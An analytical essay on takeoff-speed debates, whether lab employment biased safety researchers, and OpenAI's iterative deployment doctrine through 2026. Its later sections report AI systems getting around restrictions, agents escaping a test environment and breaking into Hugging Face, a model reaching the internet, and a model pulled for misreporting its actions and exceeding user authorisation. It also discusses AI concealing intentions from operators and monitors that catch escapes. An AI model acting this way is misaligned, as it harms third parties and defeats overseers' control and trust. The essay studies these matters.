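# Did Working at AI Labs Bias Safety Researchers Towards Gradual Takeoff?

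## Takeoff speeds, the labs and the charge of bias

Takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. Researchers who worry that such systems could escape human control have argued since at least 2008 about how long it will take and how much warning it will give. From the mid-2010s, many of them took jobs at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, chiefly DeepMind, OpenAI and later Anthropic. Over the same years, more of them came to expect a gradual takeoff, in which somewhat weaker systems transform the world before the strongest arrive. Critics suspect that working at the labs biased them, because people who earn their living by building AI in steps have a reason to believe the steps are small. Defenders answer that the researchers expected a gradual takeoff before the labs hired them, or that they came to expect it because they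 had better evidence than outsiders.

### Duration, continuity and timelines

The gradual view is usually called "slow takeoff", a name that misleads newcomers. According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* used "slow" for a takeoff of decades or centuries, "moderate" for one of months or years, and "fast" for one of minutes to days. Most of what later writers call slow is moderate on Bostrom's scale. People also tend to use the label for three claims that a person can hold independently: that takeoff will last years, that progress will have no large jumps, and that advanced AI is far off.

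Continuity, or the absence of jumps, is the claim that capability grows without large leaps relative to past trends or to the inputs used. Continuous growth can still be very quick. Scott Alexander, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, compared it to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is hardly higher than the point a millimetre away, but which nobody would want to ski down. He was discussing a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who estimated that it would take about three years to go from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, counted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman systems within a year after that. Someone who accepts Davidson's figures believes in continuity and also expects the whole economy to be transformed in about four years.

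Timelines, meaning how long until human-level AI arrives, are separate from takeoff speeds. Paul Christiano, the best-known defender of the gradual view, kept the two apart in an interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP. He put the chance that AI would be doing most human work much faster than humans at 5% or 10% within ten years, perhaps 25% within twenty and 50% within forty. His estimate of takeoff was much tighter, at one to five years between AI that doubles human productivity and AI that makes human labour obsolete. He thought that Eliezer Yudkowsky, his chief opponent, would give a good chance of that interval lasting only a month. Christiano said his own interval was relatively long by the standards of people who worry about AI, but that the world at large would find it startlingly short.

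Christiano expected takeoff to last years rather than decades because the cost of running a given AI system halves about every year. While AI does little of the world's work, halving its cost adds little to total output. Once AI systems can replace workers and researchers, halving their cost comes close to doubling the workforce, and Christiano saw too few bottlenecks to prevent several such doublings in a row.

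In practice, people who expect a gradual takeoff also tend to expect AI to arrive later. Yudkowsky complained in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) that gradualists like to present their view as the one on which AI matters sooner, even though most of them also expect its large effects at a later date. But some important figures combine short timelines with a gradual takeoff. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recommended this combination in 2023. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a reconstruction of OpenAI's strategy by two writers outside the company, is named after it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly human-level AI.) So a researcher's view of how soon AI will arrive doesn't establish whether they expect a gradual takeoff.

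### Christiano's definition and Yudkowsky's picture

The gradual view predates safety researchers' jobs at AI labs. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces it to a 2008 debate between the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky. Hanson compared the coming of AI to the Industrial Revolution, a long series of inventions with no single moment when it "happened". Yudkowsky expected a leap to superintelligence in anything from hours to a few years. Christiano took up Hanson's side in a 2018 essay, "Takeoff speeds".

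He made the view falsifiable by defining takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. He also expected an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling. The definition specifies the order of these doublings but not their dates. The four-year interval has to be complete first because any year in which output doubles lies within some four-year interval in which it also doubles, so every takeoff would otherwise count as slow. Output that doubles in *n* years grows at an annual rate of 2^(1/*n*) − 1. World output now doubles about every 25 years, which is roughly 3% growth a year. A four-year doubling requires about 19% a year, and a one-year doubling 100%. Before the explosive stage of a slow takeoff, the world would therefore spend some years growing at a rate that no one alive has seen.

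Christiano's main argument is that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably have built a slightly worse one, and that this earlier AI would already transform the world, bringing growth almost as fast and military power almost as great. As support, he cited the history of technologies such as chess engines and ships, which improved along fairly smooth curves. He likewise expected AI that is mediocre at improving AI to come before AI that is great at it, and to have already sped up progress by then. He told Alexander that he still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

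Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), accepts that something in the process is always continuous, but argues that the effects on people can still be abrupt. In his main scenario, the world economy grows at an ordinary 5% a year until everyone suddenly dies. He wrote in his commentary on the essay that one can always find a precursor, but that a precursor with 95% of the ideas need not have even 10% of the effect. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, added only a little to existing techniques yet broke the trend in playing strength. An AI that can hide only 95% of its intentions from its operators has every reason to wait, whereas one that can hide all of them may attack. Regulators can keep weaker systems out of the economy for years, so that they never affect growth figures. And a system working on its own successor inside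 one company might pass through the intermediate stages before outsiders notice.

Christiano and Yudkowsky came closest to addressing the same question when they discussed chimpanzees. Human brains are not very different from chimpanzee brains, yet only humans build spaceships. Christiano argued that evolution was never selecting for science or engineering, so large gains remained available until humans stumbled on them, whereas companies will select for usefulness all along and leave no such gains. Yudkowsky argued that it doesn't matter what evolution was selecting for, because a small change to a chimpanzee-like design produced a mind that could master almost any subject, which shows that such changes can be found. Readers can assess both arguments without knowing where either man worked.

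The work safety researchers should do depends a good deal on how fast takeoff will be. If it is gradual, Alexander observed, there will be time to test systems a little below human level and to win governments' support, and nobody has to get every detail right in advance. If it is fast, researchers must work out how to control an AI beforehand, without such systems to test their theory on. Gradual takeoff would therefore make today's models worth studying and today's companies worth influencing, which gives people who expect it a reason to work at a lab.

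### From institutes to company safety teams

Before 2015, hardly anyone could have worked on safety at an AI lab. The few people who studied the risks of advanced AI full-time were mostly at small non-profits and university institutes. MIRI, in Berkeley, began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk was founded at Cambridge in 2012. Donations and grants paid for the work, and none of these organizations trained large AI systems or sold anything that depended on them.

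Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. By 2016 it had a small group researching long-term safety. Altman, Elon Musk and others launched OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit with safety among its stated purposes. It employed safety researchers from 2016, and Christiano joined them after finishing his doctorate in 2017. Former OpenAI employees, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021, and it did safety research from the beginning.

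The labs became more commercial after the researchers joined. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, an essay against taking safety jobs at the labs, says that DeepMind merged with another Google laboratory to do commercially useful research, OpenAI set up a company and partnered with Microsoft, and Anthropic told investors it would build a model ten times more capable. OpenAI was a non-profit with little to sell in 2017, but by 2023 it was the maker of ChatGPT. Any account of how employment affected people's beliefs has to specify the lab and the period.

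### The charge as an argument

Suspicion of the labs' researchers usually appears in asides. The essay against lab jobs remarks that spending long hours with colleagues paid by the same company is bad for one's judgement about safety. A commenter on the reconstruction of OpenAI's strategy had tried several times to explain the reasoning to effective altruists (members of a movement that funds much of this research), and reported that they tended to attribute it to motivated reasoning. The sharpest version is in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, where Alexander imagines ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. He asks whether the company's bottom line wouldn't incline it to keep waiting for proof, even if it were trying to be honest.

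An aside is hard to test. Spelled out, the charge runs as follows.

1. The gradual view suits the labs' business.
2. Safety researchers at labs hold it more than comparable researchers elsewhere.
3. Employment at the labs caused the difference.
4. Better evidence did not.

Therefore the agreement of lab researchers is weak support for the gradual view.

The conclusion is about how much weight to give the researchers' testimony, not about takeoff itself. Who paid Christiano has no bearing on whether his two steps are sound. The charge matters to people who cannot judge the arguments for themselves, or who can but also give weight to the number of informed people on each side. If the lab researchers would have become gradualists whatever the truth about takeoff, such people can learn very little from how many of them there are.

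**The business interest.** Evidence for premise 1 would include documents in which a company cites a gradual takeoff to defend releasing its products, and figures for what its staff stand to gain from continued growth. The premise would be weaker if forecasts of rapid, frightening progress served the companies just as well, or if people at the labs regularly took positions that cost them money. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes possible examples of such positions, with AI executives and researchers urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint. It quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki: "The idea of racing forward at all costs seems absurd". These appeals are only indirect evidence against the premise, because a limit that binds every rival hurts a leading company much less than one it accepts alone, and a gradualist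 can want a slower race as sincerely as anyone.

**The difference in opinion.** Testing premise 2 requires comparing how people with similar training and concerns, some inside the labs and some outside, answer the same question about takeoff. If both groups had equal shares of gradualists, the premise would be false. The result depends largely on who counts as comparable and which of the three claims the question is about. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) shows how the answer can change with the claim. Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers to discuss using AI systems to develop better ones, and interviewed the 25 who agreed, including seven current lab employees and nine academics. The lab employees mostly saw a clear path to automated research through incremental improvement, while the academics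 more often saw obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough would remove. The lab employees therefore look more gradualist on continuity. But the academics were also more doubtful that automated research would lead to explosive growth, so on that question the lab employees lean more towards a fast takeoff. The sample was small and not random, few of the interviewees were the kind of safety researchers the charge is about, and nobody asked them how long takeoff would last.

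**The effect of the job.** The best evidence for premise 3 would be a record of the same people's views before and after they joined a lab, showing a shift towards gradualism that colleagues who stayed outside did not make. A shift back after they left would strengthen it. Field and his co-authors interviewed four former lab employees, who held mixed views on the path to automation, but without a record of their earlier views, the interviews can't show whether the job changed them. Gradualist writings from before the researchers were hired would count against the premise, and so would signs of a selection effect, a difference that arises from who applies, who gets the job and who stays. Some interviewees at labs said that "deep believers" often leave academia for the companies. If selection explains the difference, the researchers did not bend their views to fit their jobs. The number of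 gradualists at a lab would still be weak evidence for gradualism, since a lab that attracts gradualists will have many of them whether or not they are right.

A job can also change researchers' minds by giving them evidence, which is why premise 4 is separate from premise 3. If a researcher became a gradualist at OpenAI because the results of successive training runs fell on a smooth curve, the job led to the belief, but that doesn't make the researcher biased. One of the former lab employees interviewed gave an explanation of this sort. He said that people inside the labs remember what the systems were like two and four years ago, along with all the arguments for an imminent halt that turned out to be false. His memories are evidence of fast progress, but it would take a further argument to show that takeoff will happen without jumps. Premise 4 would gain support if the insiders' case rested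 on results that anyone could read, or if their forecasts were no better than those of informed outsiders. It would lose support if insiders had relevant results before the public did and forecast better because of them, or if outsiders with no stake in the companies also moved towards gradualism once the results were published.

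## The case for iterative deployment

OpenAI has made the fullest public argument connecting gradual takeoff to a business practice, which it calls iterative deployment. The company releases successively stronger systems to the public to learn from their use and let society adapt. This looks prudent if AI improves in small steps, because people learn something about the next system from each release. If AI improves by a leap, people learn little from the releases, which may also bring the leap closer. OpenAI developed the argument between 2019 and 2025, and relied increasingly on the forecast of gradual takeoff.

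### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but declined to release it. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people might use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam and phishing. It published a much smaller version, which MIT Technology Review put at 8% of the full size. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure it was right. It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work, but said that holding the model back would at least give researchers time to discuss what to publish.

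In May OpenAI named the procedure "staged release". It would publish increasingly large versions, leaving time after each for people to assess the model and its effects. That month it released a version with 345 million parameters and gave selected partners access to the larger ones. By August, when it released a version with 774 million, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It still planned to release the full model, but said that misuse of the August version or a partner's finding could change the plan.

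OpenAI released the full model in November. Cornell researchers had asked people to rate the credibility of text from the different versions, and the largest scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the previous one, so the increase looked small. Another partner had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Although other developers had released larger models since August, OpenAI completed the staged release to give developers of future powerful models a test case.

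OpenAI's 2019 plan already contained much of the later doctrine, including small steps, feedback from outsiders, and the option to interrupt the plan if there was bad news. But OpenAI used the steps to delay the release of a system it had already built. It had not yet argued that releasing systems was itself a way of making AI safe.

### From a preference to a forecast

OpenAI published "Planning for AGI and beyond" in February 2023, three months after it released ChatGPT. It argued that "a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one", because people, policymakers and institutions would have time to understand the technology, adapt the economy and write regulations while the stakes were fairly low. It also doubted that anyone could plan for AGI in advance, since most expert predictions had been wrong so far. The company therefore wanted quick feedback from real use,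 and hoped to minimise situations in which humanity has only one chance to get things right.

These arguments concern which transition would be preferable, so someone who expects a sudden takeoff can accept them and conclude that the world is in trouble. OpenAI's 2023 forecast was only partly gradualist. The company thought that the first AGI would be one point on a continuum, and that progress might continue at the previous decade's pace for a long time. But it also thought that an AGI able to speed up its own development might cause major changes surprisingly fast, and wrote that even after a slow start, "we expect it to happen pretty quickly in the final stages". It wanted developers to coordinate on slowing down at critical junctures, and argued in a footnote that reaching AGI soon would make a slow takeoff more likely.

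OpenAI made a stronger claim two years later, in *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025). (Alignment is the work of making AI systems do what their developers intend.) The company said it used to think of AGI as a single moment when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world, but now saw the first AGI as one of a series of increasingly useful systems. In a "discontinuous world", it reasoned, developers can only practise for the moment AGI arrives, and they treat weak systems with more caution than they seem to deserve, as OpenAI said it had done with GPT-2. In a continuous world, they make the next system safe by learning from the current one. On this view, the company concluded, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

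In 2023 OpenAI wanted a gradual transition and offered deployment as a way to bring it about. In 2025 it took gradual progress as a fact and inferred that deployment was good for safety. Someone who doubted that progress would be gradual could still have supported cautious releases on the earlier argument. But by 2025 OpenAI itself said that people who expected a discontinuity saw the release of ChatGPT as a detriment to safety, while people who expected continuity saw it as a chance to learn. A safety researcher's agreement with the company about takeoff now helped to justify its main product, and the charge of bias depends on that link between forecast and business.

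*A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* (2025) soon appeared on the website of MIRI, where researchers have long argued for fast takeoff, though it gives its author's opinions rather than the institute's. The author pointed out that continuous progress can be perfectly predictable and still lead to disaster. OpenAI had also written that within a few years AI would begin to make the world more different from today's than today's is from that of the 1500s. The author found this plausible, but thought it the opposite of slow and gradual. In the author's view, OpenAI kept making decisions that its earlier views would have condemned, so it needed to have changed its mind about something.

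The contradiction is less complete than the author suggests, since Christiano's slow takeoff is also continuous and also brings enormous change within a few years. But OpenAI found continuity reassuring, and only a long takeoff could provide that reassurance.

Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI and left in 2024 to work more independently, disputed the company's account of this history. As Nolan reported in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (2025), Brundage said that the GPT-2 release was entirely consistent with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it, since OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each one. He had taken part in the discussions, and said that none of the caution rested on thinking of AGI as discontinuous. OpenAI's texts from 2019 mostly support him, because in them the company gave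 misuse, not a theory of takeoff, as its reason for withholding the model. They also show that OpenAI was practising for more powerful systems, as it said again in 2025, but someone who expects progress in small steps has just as much reason to practise.

The dispute matters because OpenAI used the GPT-2 story as its example of what people do when they expect a jump. If Brundage is right, caution about a new model never depended on expecting a jump, so no longer expecting one is no reason to be less cautious. Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar point in his newsletter post *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* (2025), writing that the fears about GPT-2 look silly only in hindsight. OpenAI had tested whether the model was dangerous while it could still turn the model off, which is the purpose of iterative deployment.

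### Does releasing systems smooth the transition?

OpenAI's case, put together from these texts, has four premises:

- Releasing systems one after another makes the transition smoother than holding them back would.
- Weak systems teach lessons that hold for strong ones.
- Society adapts in the time available.
- The company will stop, or change its plans, once releases do more harm than good.

The promise to stop matters more as systems grow stronger, because the other arguments for iterative deployment are most persuasive while systems are too weak to do much damage.

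Releasing models as they are developed lets the public see progress more gradually. Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, granted that OpenAI was gradualist in the sense that it didn't do all its research in secret and then release the results at once. People who have used several generations of chatbots will be less shocked by the next one.

It is much less clear whether releases also smooth the growth of capability. Altman had sent a draft of the 2023 text to Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, and Soares later published his line-by-line comments. He did not think continuous deployment would do much to smooth out the sharp changes he expected. If a system begins to improve itself rapidly inside a company, it may not matter how many weaker systems the company has already sold. Soares agreed with OpenAI's sentence about quick final stages, so he and Altman had much the same forecast on this point,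 but they disagreed about whether releasing products could make the change more gradual.

Soares also suspected a bias. He told Altman that deploying weak systems to learn from them seemed to him a rationalisation for continuing the enjoyable work of making AI more capable. That enjoyment could bias a researcher at a non-profit as easily as one with shares in the company. Soares offered no separate evidence about motives, and his objection to the argument doesn't depend on them. The draft had promised that deployment would avoid a one-shot scenario, and Altman softened this to say it would "minimize" such scenarios. Soares had the impression that Altman had changed the wording to accommodate other views without changing his mind on the important disagreements.

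A release can also make the transition steeper by attracting money and competitors. Alexander called this "burning timeline." He wrote that the forecasting site Metaculus had expected superintelligence around 2043, but by early 2023 its date was 2031, which left alignment researchers eight years instead of twenty. He thought the forecasters had probably overreacted, but the direction seemed clear to him. Mowshowitz described the release of ChatGPT as a starting gun that set off a huge increase in spending on language models, brought OpenAI capital and helped turn it into a product company. None of these effects depends much on whether progress is continuous. To support the premise, OpenAI would therefore need to compare how much releases reduce the shock to the public with how much they speed up the race, which its texts don't do.

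### Do weak systems teach lessons about strong ones?

OpenAI's strongest argument for learning from use is that no one can anticipate everything in a laboratory. People use systems in ways the developers hadn't thought of, and some failures appear only then. Researchers can also now study working models, whereas those of the early 2000s had to reason about systems that nobody had built. But OpenAI conceded in 2025 that lessons from earlier models and training methods are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

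The most developed objection is that training can hide the problems developers need to see. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, made it in an online discussion in 2022, before ChatGPT existed. He was referring to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards answers that get high ratings. Training reduces the faults that raters notice but leaves the ones they miss, and it may even teach the model to produce answers whose faults are hard to notice. Customers prefer systems that look good, so companies have a reason to keep training until no fault is visible. Wentworth concluded that the danger of an AI takeover might never look more obvious than it already did, however slowly takeoff went.

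A gradualist in the discussion replied that people do notice such faults. He thought most machine-learning researchers could tell that Facebook's news feed was optimizing for clicks in a way its users disliked. Wentworth answered that companies fix this kind of fault because customers complain. A feed that shows people only what they already believe looks fine to each of them, so the fault lasts longer. The disagreement depends on whether someone other than the customer can find hidden faults in time, for example by studying a model's internal workings or by testing it in situations where it gains nothing by hiding a fault. If so, developers can still learn the lesson from weak systems. But Soares noted to Altman that such research is another way to learn from existing systems, and a developer can do much of it without releasing them.

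Lessons from deployment may also stop applying as models become more capable. Mowshowitz expected that at certain levels of capability safety methods would stop working and failures would become far more dangerous at about the same time, since the same new abilities would cause both. In its reply, MIRI pointed to an example from OpenAI's own publications. In 2025 OpenAI cited AI-written critiques, which help people spot flaws in a model's work, as a safety method that improves with capability. That research dated from June 2022, and a year later OpenAI announced that its current alignment techniques would not scale to superintelligence, because people cannot reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves.

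Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, raised a more practical version of the same worry with Nolan. He said that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are minor, and that some of OpenAI's new systems could differ a good deal from anything it had released before. Lessons from one release carry over to the next only if the steps are small, and the case for iterative deployment assumes that AI progress will happen in small steps. The size of the steps is also partly the company's choice, since it decides how much to change before it releases again.

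### Does society adapt in time?

Alexander's most telling objection on Astral Codex Ten is that OpenAI's reasoning supports small steps with pauses in between, but OpenAI was not pausing. A company that wanted society to adjust to each system would release one, then wait until people had adapted to it and alignment researchers had learned everything they could from it before releasing another. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February 2023 and planned to announce GPT-4 within months. Alexander wrote that nobody thought society had even partially adapted to any of them.

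Alexander then tried to construct a better argument for the company. If responsible developers are two years ahead of irresponsible ones, they can use that lead to slow down now, while models are weak, or later, when models are strong enough for alignment researchers to study the dangerous behaviour directly. The extra time would be more useful later, so the developers should hurry now and pause near the end. Alexander doubted that such a lead existed, since rivals had caught up with OpenAI's language models within months. The alignment researchers he had talked to were already fully occupied with existing systems. One of them thought the case for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on.

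OpenAI said in 2023 that a gradual transition would leave time for regulation, and the record since then offers a rough test of that claim. In September 2026 the company was still asking for basic rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, announced that the company was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements and would support state laws until Congress acted. Defenders of iterative deployment can count this as progress, since few politicians were discussing such rules before ChatGPT. But the models had gone through several generations by then, and society could still adapt too late.

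### Will the company stop?

OpenAI said in 2023 that the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment could shift, "in which case we would significantly change our plans around continuous deployment". Its examples of harms that might shift the balance were empowering malicious actors, disrupting society and the economy, and accelerating an unsafe race. Soares told Altman that he found the sentence too vague to understand and asked him to spell it out. The published version differs from the draft only in the closing words "around continuous deployment".

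Alexander compared OpenAI with ExxonMobil, but admitted that the comparison is unfair in one respect, because every bit of warming does harm, whereas early chatbots may do almost none. An AI company therefore has a better excuse for waiting. He wanted a promise with a trigger, like a binding commitment by ExxonMobil to change course when warming passed 1.5 degrees. OpenAI's charter came closer to this. It committed the company to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that was near to building AGI, typically one with a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But Alexander asked who would decide when the chance was better than even.

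Without a trigger, much depends on who bears the burden of proof. Brundage felt that the 2025 text treated concerns as alarmist and demanded overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before anyone acted on them: "otherwise, just keep shipping", as Nolan quoted him. MIRI's reply put the burden on OpenAI, which was asking the public to accept that more capable AI would help solve the alignment problem while admitting that this was unproven. The reply compared OpenAI's appeals to uncertainty with a 1954 tobacco industry advertisement and a 1997 Mobil advertisement, both of which said that the science was not yet settled.

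The text is better than these readings suggest in one respect, because OpenAI also wrote that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise, and that it might restrict a dangerous system to trusted users or controlled settings. But even if the risks outweighed the benefits, the company said it would work hard to reduce them so that the world could have the benefits. It described many ways to keep going but no condition under which it would give up on a system. Mowshowitz, who thought releases were useful on balance in 2025, said iterative deployment can be great if developers use it in part to work out when to stop.

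### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI's first publicly reported test of the doctrine in 2026 appeared to succeed, though the deployment was only inside the company. In July OpenAI described a model, built to work alone for long periods, that it had given to a limited number of its own staff. The model sometimes got around restrictions to finish a task, which OpenAI's evaluations had not predicted. The company withdrew access, turned the failures into new evaluations, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, then restored limited access. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". Mowshowitz had already distinguished this closed kind of deployment from open release, and thought a developer could responsibly be far more aggressive with closed deployment because it has better options if something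 goes wrong.

The same summer, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment during an internal test of hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that an unreleased model was involved. Other admissions followed, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* mentions one about an Australian government website.

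According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it collected evidence from smaller ones. The company was also worried about a coming model, Astra. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. This made Astra the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of its own risk framework. OpenAI went ahead with the release under stronger safeguards.

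Later that month a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error, and OpenAI paused again. It also cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), this was because the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more inclined to go beyond what users had authorised. Altman described the decision as a normal part of business, since the model would not have been good for users. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's "aspirational north star" was for this documentation to amount to a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk that aviation and nuclear power require.

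A critic of iterative deployment would see these events as evidence that the most important lesson has to be learned before release. OpenAI had promised to watch the effects of its products and change course if they turned bad. The harm came from systems that were not yet products, and it was not among the examples the company gave in 2023 of what might shift the balance. Despite its experience with several generations of ChatGPT, OpenAI had not contained its test systems well enough. A rule that must be met before training can continue addresses this danger and puts the burden of proof roughly where Brundage and the MIRI author wanted it.

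A gradualist sees these incidents as survivable warnings that arrived before anything worse, as gradualists had expected. Among the arguments Alexander constructed for OpenAI in 2023 was the hope that an AI would at some point do something frightening and people would agree that the technology was dangerous while there was still time to respond. OpenAI also used the Hugging Face incident to test its new monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the company replayed the record of the incident through the system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. In the September incident, the system raised an alert within 15 minutes. The September result is better evidence because the replay was OpenAI's own test on a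 case it already knew about.

Both readings can be right, because they concern different claims. The order of events, with limited harm first, is some evidence for a gradual takeoff, but not strong evidence. People who expect a fast takeoff can also expect clumsy systems to do damage before more capable ones exist, and the hidden faults Wentworth describes would not show up in incidents like these. The events count against OpenAI's 2025 argument for the value of public release, because what OpenAI learned about containment came from models in testing and training. OpenAI can reply that deployment includes internal use, as it did in July, but then iterative deployment is no longer a reason to sell the systems.

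OpenAI kept its promise to stop better than its critics had feared. It halted training, and Help Net Security reports that the new security requirements caused it significant costs and delays. But it stopped only after the harm had occurred. In November, California sued the company. According to ITPro, the state's attorney general alleged 80 incidents of lost control and a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. No court has yet weighed these claims. If they are true, OpenAI had many earlier occasions to conclude that the balance had shifted.

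### OpenAI's position at the end of 2026

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, described how the company was resuming frontier training after its pause, with stronger containment. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided the company's safeguards among three stages at which something could go wrong: containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and protection against misuse and misalignment at scale after public release.

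The company also let outsiders examine its models and safeguards before release. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how four organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) began this work from inside the company, starting with models in training and internal use. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the terms fell short of the employee-level access that Altman had pledged in September. For instance, Apollo may not publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish the finding independently, though it may tell readers when OpenAI has refused.

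The largest change came around early December. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far future systems may exceed human abilities. The limits would rise as confidence in safety grew, and developers would have to show at each threshold that their safeguards were adequate before continuing. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of their post, adds the commercial reason for common rules: a lab that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors.

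In 2025 OpenAI had assumed that progress was naturally gradual and that this made its releases safe. Now it was asking the industry to agree to a gradual pace, which makes sense only if progress might otherwise outrun the safeguards. The proposal resembles the procedure Alexander had said a sincere gradualist would follow, with a wait between one system and the next. OpenAI wanted the first check to concern how well people can monitor a model, but it did not say where the threshold would lie or what a developer would have to show to pass.

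## The compute overhang argument for moving sooner

The limits OpenAI proposed in December 2026 would sometimes make developers wait. In 2023, the company had argued that waiting could be dangerous, because if developers stop while chips keep improving, they may later make a sudden leap. By this argument, a lab that wants a gradual takeoff should keep developing AI. The argument can therefore lead people who prefer a gradual takeoff to want AI built sooner, which AI companies already want.

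### The safest of four combinations

OpenAI made the argument in a footnote to "Planning for AGI and beyond". AGI could arrive soon or late, and the takeoff that follows could be slow or fast, which gives four combinations. The company wrote that "many of us think the safest quadrant" is short timelines with a slow takeoff. It argued that if AGI comes soon, developers would find it easier to coordinate, and takeoff would probably be slower because there would be less of a compute overhang, meaning computing power that is already available but not yet used for training.

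A slow takeoff looks even safer if AGI arrives late, since the world would have more time to adapt beforehand and just as long during takeoff. The two outside writers who reconstructed OpenAI's reasoning accepted this. They argued for hurrying on the grounds that a slow takeoff becomes less likely the longer AGI takes. In 2023 there were only a handful of frontier labs, all Western, and most acknowledged the risks of AI. Training also took so much computing power that it was obvious who was doing it. Later there might be more labs, including Chinese ones, and a new computing technology or a sudden influx of money might let one of them scale up abruptly.

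The writers' argument, like Alexander's case for pausing late, assumes that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it. A commenter guessed that a pause gains six months at the present level of AI and loses three months at a later level. On those figures, a pause is worthwhile unless a month at the later level is worth more than two months now.

Another commenter objected that no company can choose a slow takeoff, because the speed of takeoff depends mostly on the technology, but still thought acceleration might be a good bet. The commenter supposed that if Yudkowsky is right about takeoff, acceleration by the labs lowers humanity's chance of survival from 1% to zero. If unused computing power matters a great deal and alignment is only moderately hard, acceleration might raise the chance from 5% to 50%. With these odds, acceleration is the better policy even for someone who thinks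 Yudkowsky is probably right. But this conclusion depends almost entirely on the supposed rise from 5% to 50%, for which the commenter had no evidence.

### How large a jump would a halt allow?

Suppose the computing power used in the largest training run normally grows fivefold a year, and governments forbid larger runs for two years. The jump in computing power when the ban ends depends on what kept growing during it. If chip performance per dollar grew 1.4-fold a year and nothing else changed, a developer with the same budget could buy about twice as much computing power (1.4 × 1.4). If chip stocks and budgets also grew as they would have without the ban, the developer could immediately start a run 25 times as large (5 × 5).

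A doubling is only about five months of normal growth. The largest run would still be about a thirteenth of the size it would have reached without the ban, so the ban would have delayed progress by about nineteen months. OpenAI's warning holds only if the jump is close to 25-fold, in which case developers would have caught up completely and society would face two years of growth at once.

Current growth rates are close to those in the example. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, estimates in *Trends in AI* (2026) that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. Chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023, though Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* shows that it hardly moved until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers switched to a new generation.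 A halt that spanned such a switch would leave a larger overhang than growth at the average rate would.

| What keeps growing during a two-year halt | Growth per year | Possible jump afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar, as assumed in the example | 1.4-fold | about 2-fold |
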